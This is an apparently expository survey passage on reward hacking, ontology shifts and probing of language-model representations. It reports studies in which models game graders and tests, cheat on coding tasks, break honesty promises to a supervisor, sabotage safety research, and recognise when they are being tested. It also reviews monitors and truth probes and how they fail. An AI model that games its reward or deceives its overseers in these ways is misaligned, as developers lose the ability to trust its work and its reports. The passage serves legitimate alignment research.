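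Size again seems to matter less than training. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues asked each of 77 models 35,000 questions about 128 objects. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, were closer to people than models without this training, and the number of parameters had little influence. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how five language models and 20 people rated 766 words. Larger models were somewhat closer to people, but size explained only about 16% of the variation, and the improvement was uneven across the ten aspects of meaning tested.

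Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. Models trained only on text matched people less well on features involving the senses and movement than on other features. Models can also give answers similar to people's but organise the concepts differently. For figurative language such as sarcasm, *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong surface agreement between models and people, but much weaker agreement on how the sentences relate to one another.

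These tests use common objects and everyday language. We expect the most agreement there, because many separate observations show whether something is a lion or a banjo, and the training data contain plenty of examples.

### Concepts people don't have

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without learning from people, and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in the network that human players lacked.

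Researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity on its preferred lines of play with its activity on inferior ones, and searched for directions in that activity that distinguished the two. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it, and if it seemed to be better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games. They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on these directions, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better than before. No grandmaster practiced without seeing the solutions, so practice alone may account for some of the improvement.

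So the best human players could learn some AlphaZero concepts that were new to them. But the method selected for concepts that could be taught, so we can't use it to estimate how many couldn't be. AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts didn't make it pursue the wrong goal, because the rules of chess define a win by the position on the board, whatever concepts a player uses. People's goals for a greenhouse or a hospital have no such definition.

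A network can also predict well without forming a concept that people consider fundamental. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. A physicist would explain these orbits with Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned this law or an equivalent, the researchers trained it a little further to predict forces, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula they found was not Newton's law, and it changed when they used different sets of solar systems.

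In the same study, networks trained on the board game Othello tended to treat two different positions as alike if the same moves were legal in both. That is enough to predict the next legal move, but someone who cared about the colour of a particular piece would need the network to tell such positions apart.

Neither result proves that the network lacked the concept entirely, because the test measures what a network uses most readily when it learns a new task. Prediction can also succeed without the deeper concept, as when Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them with a force. But the orbit study is evidence against assuming that accurate predictions must come from the model a person would have used. A designer who wrote a goal in terms of force might have found nothing stable in this network that corresponded to force.

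Today's language models are somewhere between these cases. They first learn from human text, and developers then train many of them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. If that reward depends only on whether a program runs or a proof is valid, it doesn't directly favour human concepts. The instruction tuning that Studdiford and colleagues studied moved models' concepts closer to people's, but it trains models on responses people would want, so the result may not apply to this kind of reinforcement learning. The comparison of vision tasks suggests that changing the objective can change which concepts a network forms, though those networks didn't begin with human text. A more direct test would give a language model the same odd-one-out questions before and after extended reinforcement learning.

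### Does understanding human values remove the problem?

Some researchers think language models have already solved much of the original difficulty. In his essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett recalled that earlier writers on AI risk had thought it would be very hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes as people would. He argued that GPT-4 came close to providing one, because anyone could describe an outcome to it, ask how good it was, and get an answer about as sensible as most people's. Barnett saw this as evidence that one important part of alignment was easier than expected, but he didn't claim that it solved alignment as a whole.

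In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that human values are simple enough, and common enough in the training data, for a model to learn them early, before it becomes dangerously capable. Developers can also adjust everything inside a network during training, which no parent or government can do to a person's brain. Belrose and Pope expected such training to shape what a model wants as well as what it knows.

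The opposing view predates language models. In *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), Rob Bensinger argued that a superintelligent AI would understand what people meant but would have no reason to act on it unless its designers had already given it that goal. By the time it was intelligent enough to explain human values to them, it might be too late to change its own. Yudkowsky replied similarly to Barnett, saying he had never doubted that a superintelligence could answer questions about what people value. The difficulty, he said, was getting those values into its preferences.

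Barnett's observation answers part of Bensinger's argument. GPT-4 could discuss human values though it was far from capable of taking over, so designers may be able to use that understanding while they can still change the system. For instance, they could have a language model judge the plans of a more capable agent. If they can turn the model's judgments into the agent's goal, understanding human values doesn't have to motivate the agent by itself.

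But then the judge is a proxy, and it has to be right about the plans that score highest. Suppose it assesses a million plans with 99.99% accuracy, making 100 errors. If it rates 50 harmful plans as excellent, along with the only ten plans that really are, then 50 of its 60 top-rated plans are harmful. A test on ordinary plans would find very few errors.

Defenders of the first view can reply that an agent doesn't have to use the judge to search a million plans for the highest score. It could act on its own understanding of what people want, as a helpful colleague does. This seems right, and it may describe much of what current language models do. But training has to have produced an agent with that motive, and ordinary good behaviour doesn't show that it did, just as correct answers in training don't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. A good grasp of human values would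 be equally useful to an agent that only wanted its evaluators' approval.

Designers could instead add a second judge. If its errors were unrelated to the first judge's, it would catch nearly all of the 50 harmful plans. But Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ordered items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models that similar may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement about a plan would be weaker evidence than agreement between judges that had learned about the world in different ways.

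## Have changes in what a model knows produced new reward hacking?

The greenhouse agent started using the lamp because it had learned something new, while its reward and search effort stayed the same. Experiments on reward hacking, in which a system scores well but fails at the intended task, rarely change only what the system knows.

### Searching harder with the same knowledge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its ratings as the true objective. As proxies, they used smaller reward models trained to imitate its choices between pairs of answers. One way they optimised a proxy was to generate $n$ answers to each prompt with a language model and keep the one the proxy rated highest.

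Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, so that $d$ grows with $n$. The true score, measured from where it started, followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole improvement has gone. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The language model learned nothing during this procedure, because only the selection among its answers changed. Search alone can therefore cause over-optimisation.

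They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one presumably knew more, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was nearly the same. This is some evidence against a large effect of knowledge, though they tested only two sizes.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula relates performance to optimisation effort and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

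In another, more drastic case, Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the number of citations, legal terms and words in a response, not on whether the answer was right. During training, this proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

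After training, only 10.9% of the model's responses contained a properly formatted answer, down from 90%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept increasing for responses longer than that. The model therefore wrote until it reached the limit, which cut off the answer that was supposed to come last. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but there were only about 35 such answers.

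Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model also learned to be noncommittal. Either way, we don't need a change of ontology to explain the result. Training favoured longer responses, and a model can write them without representing the length limit or the scoring rule.

### Larger networks and better observations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agents' abilities as well as their training. They built nine pairs of true and proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each pair, they trained networks of different sizes on the proxy and measured the true reward.

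The paper calls four of the nine proxies "ontological" because they use a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time as a measure of congestion. The term doesn't refer to a change in the agent's ontology. Four other proxies include the right quantities but give them the wrong weights, and one measures traffic on only part of the road. The true reward fell for three of the four ontological proxies, one of the four with wrong weights, and the one that covered only part of the road. With so few cases, the difference between the types could be due to chance.

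In four of these five cases, the fall was sudden. In one, the agent controls a car trying to join a motorway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slows the others a little. Above a certain size, the networks stop the car before it can merge. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway. If the twentieth joins, all 20 might travel at 20 metres per second. If it stays where it is, the other 19 might travel at 25, which raises the average to 23.75 even though the twentieth car never reaches its destination. Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions, and point out that they are hard to predict from trends in smaller networks.

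The larger networks may have stopped the car because they predicted traffic better, but the experiment can't show this. Each agent had one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward, and the researchers always made both the same size. Enlarging them together could have improved the agent's predictions, its control of the car, or the training process.

They also varied other abilities, testing each with one proxy. Longer training in Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Neither change necessarily affects what an agent knows about its world.

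The experiment on observations comes closer to varying what the agent knows. In the COVID-19 simulation, the agent decides how strict social distancing should be, but it sees test results rather than the true number of infections. The proxy rewards low infections and light restrictions, while the true reward also includes the political cost. When the researchers tested more of the simulated population, giving the agent more accurate information, its true reward tended to fall slightly, with no clear change in the proxy.

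The direction of this result fits the idea that better knowledge can hurt. But the greenhouse agent changed plans because the new plan scored higher on the proxy, and here the proxy didn't clearly rise. More testing also improved the agent's estimate of something it already observed, rather than adding a new variable. Finally, the researchers trained agents at each testing rate, so training could have happened to find different policies as the information changed.

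### Agents that exploit their own world models

Some agents learn an explicit world model and then practise inside it, so researchers can change the model while keeping the reward and the search method fixed. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate part of the video game Doom where the player must avoid fireballs, then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation. In one version, the controller usually got a perfect score in the imitation but did worse in the real game than an agent that acted at random. It had found behaviour that worked only because the model was wrong about situations unlike its training data, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as optimizing "against the quirks of a neural network".

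Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation's predictions more random. *World Models* (2018) reports that controllers that did well in a more random imitation generally did better in the real game, because the randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit. The experiment changed little besides the world model, but adding noise to a model's predictions doesn't give it new variables.

Unlike in the greenhouse, a more accurate model could only help here, because the score in the real game measured what the researchers wanted.

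*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found the same benefit from correcting errors in robotics. A world model predicted that a cube would attach itself to a robot arm even when the gripper missed it. A planner trained with this model exploited the error, and better search couldn't have fixed that. The researchers collected the planner's failures, trained the world model on them, and retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with this world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The planner was retrained too, so these figures don't measure the effect of knowledge alone.

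Other researchers try to limit the damage. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a method that penalises parts of imagined episodes where the world model's predictions are badly wrong. *RENEW* (2026) describes a way to use preferences to repair an exploited model.

Agents don't always exploit their models much. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares the rewards an agent predicted with those it received on a simulated task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright, and finds only small differences. The paper suggests that the agent may avoid exploiting its model because it plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives theoretical support for short horizons by deriving how far ahead an agent can plan without a relaxed form of exploitation.

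### Training on documents about reward hacking

Researchers can give a language model new information by training it on documents. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) generated two sets of fictional documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model, one in which Claude always hacks its reward when it can and one in which it never does. Neither set included demonstrations of reward hacking, and both used related words about equally often.

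The researchers trained copies of several models on each set of documents and tested them on tasks that created an incentive to hack. Their largest model hacked in 4.7% of cases before this training, 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and 3.5% after training on the other set. For a version of Claude Haiku, the figures were 4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%. Another model showed no increase after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and the researchers didn't know why.

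The models had no reward training between the documents and these tests, so a longer search for reward can't explain the differences. When the researchers then applied more realistic training, nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviour disappeared, although smaller effects sometimes remained.

The set of documents in which Claude never hacks controls well for the mere mention of reward hacking. The other set said that Anthropic's training environments were vulnerable, which could help any model inclined to exploit them. But it also described Claude as exploiting such weaknesses whenever possible, so the model may have been imitating the Claude in the documents.

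*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models had hints about possible hacks and trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still cheated, but its behaviour didn't become worse more generally. The study is better evidence about the consequences of reward hacking than about whether knowledge causes it.

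Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced part of this result at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. But according to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in this reproduction.

In their own experiment, Jose and Stastny hoped that training on documents could have the same effect as an inoculation prompt. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then rewarded the model for passing faulty tests, and compared it with a model that hadn't trained on the documents. In nearly every run, the document-trained model was cheating after 10 to 15 steps of training, sooner and more reliably than the other model.

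The document-trained model spoke favourably of reward hacking when asked, but this didn't protect it from misalignment. After learning to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Inoculation prompting, however, gave scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

The proxy and the reward training were the same with and without the documents, so the documents seem to have caused the earlier cheating. But as Jose and Stastny point out, the documents supplied both factual knowledge of the hacks and a positive view of them. Documents that gave the same facts neutrally would help separate the two effects.

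### Changing only beliefs about the grader

A language model's *grader* is the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do what they believe the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, wrote documents about what each party prefers. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the model had no character to imitate.

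They train two copies of the same model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature $f$ and the developer prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The two parties' documents match in number, length and tone. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy produces $f$, the researchers calculate

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{developer does not}) - R(\text{developer wants } f,\ \text{grader does not}).$$

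A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents have to cover both parties because, in early tests, models that learned one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it. The researchers also trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer, and checked that the method could identify whom each model was trained to please.

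They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could complete a coding task by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

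The late version's two copies started out identical, had similar amounts of extra training, and received no reward afterwards. The 78-point difference between them therefore comes from their beliefs, unless the documents differed in some way the researchers missed, which they acknowledge is possible. This is the clearest evidence so far that changing what a language model knows about its evaluator can change whether it does what its developers want. Comparing the early and late versions is harder because reinforcement learning also changed much else about the model.

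Still, this was a change of belief and not an ontology shift, because the model's new beliefs used concepts it already had. Højmark and colleagues depend on the model's ontology matching theirs, because the documents will have the wrong effect if the model has a different concept of its grader. They expect a match because the user, the developer and the grader all matter so much in how a model is trained and used.

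### When a model begins to distinguish its grader from its task

A model might start out treating "correct" and "accepted by the tests" as a single property, just as the first greenhouse model had a single temperature. If it later learned to distinguish the two, that would be an ontology shift. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a similar change, in which a model comes to represent the evaluator separately from the task.

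The coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues may include such a change. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of cheating solutions as correct. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. This looks like one concept dividing into two, but the model may just have learned to apply a distinction it already had, since training on large amounts of code had probably taught it to tell a correct program from one that only passes its tests.

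They also tested what happens when the proxy changes. At about step 180, when 40% of the model's solutions were cheating, they replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. Cheating fell to 3%, but the model remained about as good at explaining how to exploit the old tests. When the researchers brought the flawed tests back 80 steps later, cheating reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

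The flawed tests were the same both times, so the model must have kept something that helped it return to cheating. This could have been knowledge of the flaws, or a tendency to cheat that the complete tests had suppressed but not removed.

When Beigi and colleagues removed directions from the model's internal activity, its cheating rate fell by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on programming fell only from 61% to 59%. Højmark and colleagues report a related finding by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. This difference grew during training, and suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. These interventions show that such representations contribute to what a model does, but they don't show that reward hacking began because the representations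 formed.

### Do more capable models hack more?

If new knowledge often led to reward hacking, more capable models might hack more. The evidence is mixed. Qi, Wright and colleagues write in *training a misaligned reward seeker* that eliminating reward hacking is very hard when developers use large amounts of reinforcement learning, and will probably get harder as models get smarter. Anthropic also said, in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

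But some newer models have hacked less. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic report, gives results on coding problems that have no legitimate solution. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of knowledge, because developers change a model's size, data, reward training and safeguards from one release to the next. A newer model may also cheat less on familiar tests while finding exploits that nobody has thought to test for.

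### Why an ontology shift is hard to isolate

The experiments show that harder search can cause over-optimisation even when a model learns nothing, and that new beliefs about a grader can change a model's behaviour without further search for reward. None has shown that a new variable in a model's ontology makes it exploit a proxy it previously pursued as intended.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers give language models new information in words. If a model understands the words, it probably already has most of the concepts they express. Training for longer might produce new concepts, but it also changes a model's skills and habits.

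The greenhouse example requires both a flawed proxy and a world model whose variables an experimenter can change while leaving everything else alone. The experiments with simpler agents each lack one of these. Ha and Schmidhuber could alter their agent's world model directly, but they wanted a high score in the real game, so the score wasn't a flawed proxy. Pan and colleagues had flawed proxies, but they varied the size of whole networks rather than the variables in a separate world model.

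## Can a reward be attached to what a network represents internally?

The grower wants to reward warm air around the plants but can only measure the thermometer's reading. If the agent's network contains an estimate of the air temperature, the grower could read that estimate and base the reward on it. The agent would then earn nothing by pointing the lamp at the thermometer. The theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't rule this out, because it covers only feedback that depends on an agent's behaviour.

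This works only if the grower finds the right estimate and the estimate stays accurate and readable while training uses it as a reward.

### How to train a probe

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*, often several thousand of them. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one fact from these numbers. To build one, the grower could collect a few hundred past situations in which someone checked the air separately, run the network on each, and record the activations $x$ at one layer. Training then looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make

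$$p(\text{warm}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

high when the air was warm and low when it was cold. The network itself doesn't change.

Researchers usually score a probe by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The labelled examples may not determine which fact the probe reads. Suppose the activations include an estimate $a$ of the air temperature and an estimate $s$ of the sensor's temperature, and the two were equal on every labelled day. Any weighted average of the two then fits the labels. Training usually favours small weights, so it would weight them equally. If a lamp then warms the sensor to 20 degrees while the air is at 10, the average is 15, and the probe correctly classifies the air as too cold. But if the network stores the sensor's temperature at three times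 the scale, as $3s$, the smallest weights that fit the labels give $0.1a + 0.9s$. This equals 19 degrees, so the probe classifies the air as warm enough. A probe can therefore depend mostly on whichever quantity the network stores at the largest scale.

### A search without labels

People can't label questions they can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes one version with the answer "Yes" and another with "No". It records the activations for both, then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" versions and for all the "No" versions, so that the word itself no longer separates them. Finally, it looks for a probe whose probabilities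 of truth for the two versions, $p^+$ and $p^-$, minimise

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, these probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer was equally common, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also showed the models a series of wrong answers to see if they would continue the pattern. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its probe's accuracy didn't fall.

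In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the method's score does not distinguish truth from other yes-or-no properties. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, both terms are zero. A probe for an even number of letters therefore scores as well as a probe for the truth, so the score does not determine which one the search finds.

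Farquhar and colleagues tested this method by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes were supposed to classify the reviews as positive or negative, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and in many runs they identified the added word perfectly. When the added text was instead the randomly chosen opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to an implicit assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

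The Alice result is more worrying for eliciting latent knowledge, because a probe that tracks what a character thinks behaves like a human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that don't use labels to have the same problem.

### False answers and false measurements

Labels could still be enough if a probe trained on questions people can check also works on questions they can't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, models prompted with Bob accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

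The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's next answer would repeat Bob's mistakes. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

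A probe trained on Bob's false answers set the floor, with an average AUC of 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions set the ceiling, with an average of 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUC of about 0.79, and contrast-consistent search recovered 54%. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%. Probes in the middle layers carried over most reliably.

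Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of anomaly detection, similar to the idea ARC later pursued. They recorded the probes' typical outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual patterns. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95, although the detector had been given no false answers.

So a model can keep a usable record of the right answer while giving a different one. But these models had learned to give the right answers when responding as Alice, so they almost certainly represented the truth in a form that people use.

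*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied a setup closer to the SmartVault. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short computer program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements then record how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed list mentions a diamond. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In some of the others, the robber takes the diamond but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. For instance, a rock of equal hardness may be in its place, and someone may have replaced the functions that report the shine and the list.

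The task is to train a model to predict the measurements, then tell the real diamonds from the faked ones without labels for the untrusted examples. One of the better methods trains a probe to recognise signs of tampering from examples where the tampering failed, which can be identified because only some of the measurements show a diamond.

On the diamond programs, four methods beat simple baselines. On a dataset of stories about an AI that has to make a profit, the best method did far worse than a probe trained on the true answers, and some probes trained on the trusted examples ranked fakes above real successes. On a dataset of computer functions that pass their tests but may be wrong, no method closed much of the gap with a probe trained on the true answers. Evidence from failed tampering helps only if the system sometimes fails when it tampers, and the function dataset had no strong evidence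 of this kind.

### Do truth probes work in new situations?

More recent probes are very accurate on data like their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each using one of five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and also worked well on the other four.

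The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model first answered a science question on its own, correctly or incorrectly, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected. Both closely resemble cases where a reporter would have to choose between the truth and what someone wants or expects to hear.

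A single probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so the network did contain a general distinction between true and false, which the probes trained on narrower sets did not detect. This only partly helps a designer, who would still have to collect examples of every important kind of lie in advance.

Ying and colleagues also shifted the model's activations along the directions that the probes read. Shifting them along the general truth direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while shifting them along directions specific to one subject improved the answers. The model may therefore represent truth in general without using that representation when it answers, so a reward tied to the representation might not change the model's behaviour.

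A probe can be accurate on simple facts and still get negated ones backwards. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were almost perfect from a network's fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10, they had an AUC near 0 on the same facts with "not" added, which means they nearly always rated false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

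A probe should also be compared with a classifier that sees only the words. Tsatsos (2026) made this comparison in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* for probes that detect harmful requests. One test set used the same alarming words in harmless and harmful questions, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. The probes beat the word-based classifier there by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On a second set the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting how a request sounds.

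### Asking a second model

A probe answers one question, whereas ARC's reporter should answer any question in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do something similar. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that has been trained further. The researchers give it a prompt containing a question and some placeholder words, then add the activations they want to ask about to the oracle's own activations at those placeholders. The training used about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions and about the text surrounding an activation.

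The researchers then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. For a model that gave hints about a word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. For a model that followed coded instructions without revealing them, the figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only questioned the model, without looking inside it, did better than the oracle.

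*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that these systems hallucinate and give vague answers. It also reports that activations contain much of the text the model has just read, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it without using anything the model concluded. In the SmartVault, such an oracle would act much like the human simulator.

Karvonen and colleagues' secrets guard against this, since the secret word never appears in the text. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training still depends on questions whose answers the researchers know. Their method doesn't need such answers. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.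 The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions can contain invented details, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. To check that the descriptions had some connection to the model's behaviour, the researchers took one of Claude planning to rhyme with "rabbit", replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", and used the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

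The researchers also used the method to look for signs that Claude believed it was being tested. They found these signs more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. They could check the signs only through these comparisons because, as they note, nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly.

### When the network changes and the probe doesn't

Suppose the grower has found a good probe for air temperature. The probe's weights are fixed, but each further training step changes the network and may move the feature. If the feature's direction in activation space turns by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the gap between the probe's warm and cold scores shrinks to $\cos\theta$ times its former size. A turn of 35 degrees leaves 82% of the gap, and a turn of 90 degrees leaves none.

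Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions that developers had trained to follow instructions or to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the test set with alarming words.

Other probes degraded much faster. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, made 2,520 comparisons on two models. Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, while ordinary fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Across all the updates, probes for private information had large drops most often, in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. The more stable probes were tested on the same questions as in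 Tsatsos's main experiment, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

New probes that Duan trained on the changed models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by comparing activations from before and after the update and adjusting for the difference. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

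*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a faster decline, with probes falling almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An *affine map*, which stretches, rotates and shifts the new activations to match the old ones, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half the loss. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that "anchored" probes, which describe an activation by its similarity to reference examples, also hold up better, with an average loss below 5 points in every setting tested.

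Like de Blanc's $\phi$, the affine map carries an old variable into a new model. When the greenhouse agent's old "temperature" variable splits, this map too could bind it to the sensor. Ordinary fine-tuning probably leaves most of a network's concepts intact, so the studies of ageing probes don't test what happens when a concept splits.

### Using the features as a reward

Rewarding a probe's output during training adds another danger, because the training favours whatever raises that output. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire tried this to reduce hallucinations (invented facts) in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

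A larger model with web search first labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or invented. One probe learned to find factual claims, and another to estimate whether each was invented, with an AUC of 0.94 on new examples. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and the reward was these scores multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

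These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the text written by the model in training. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations.

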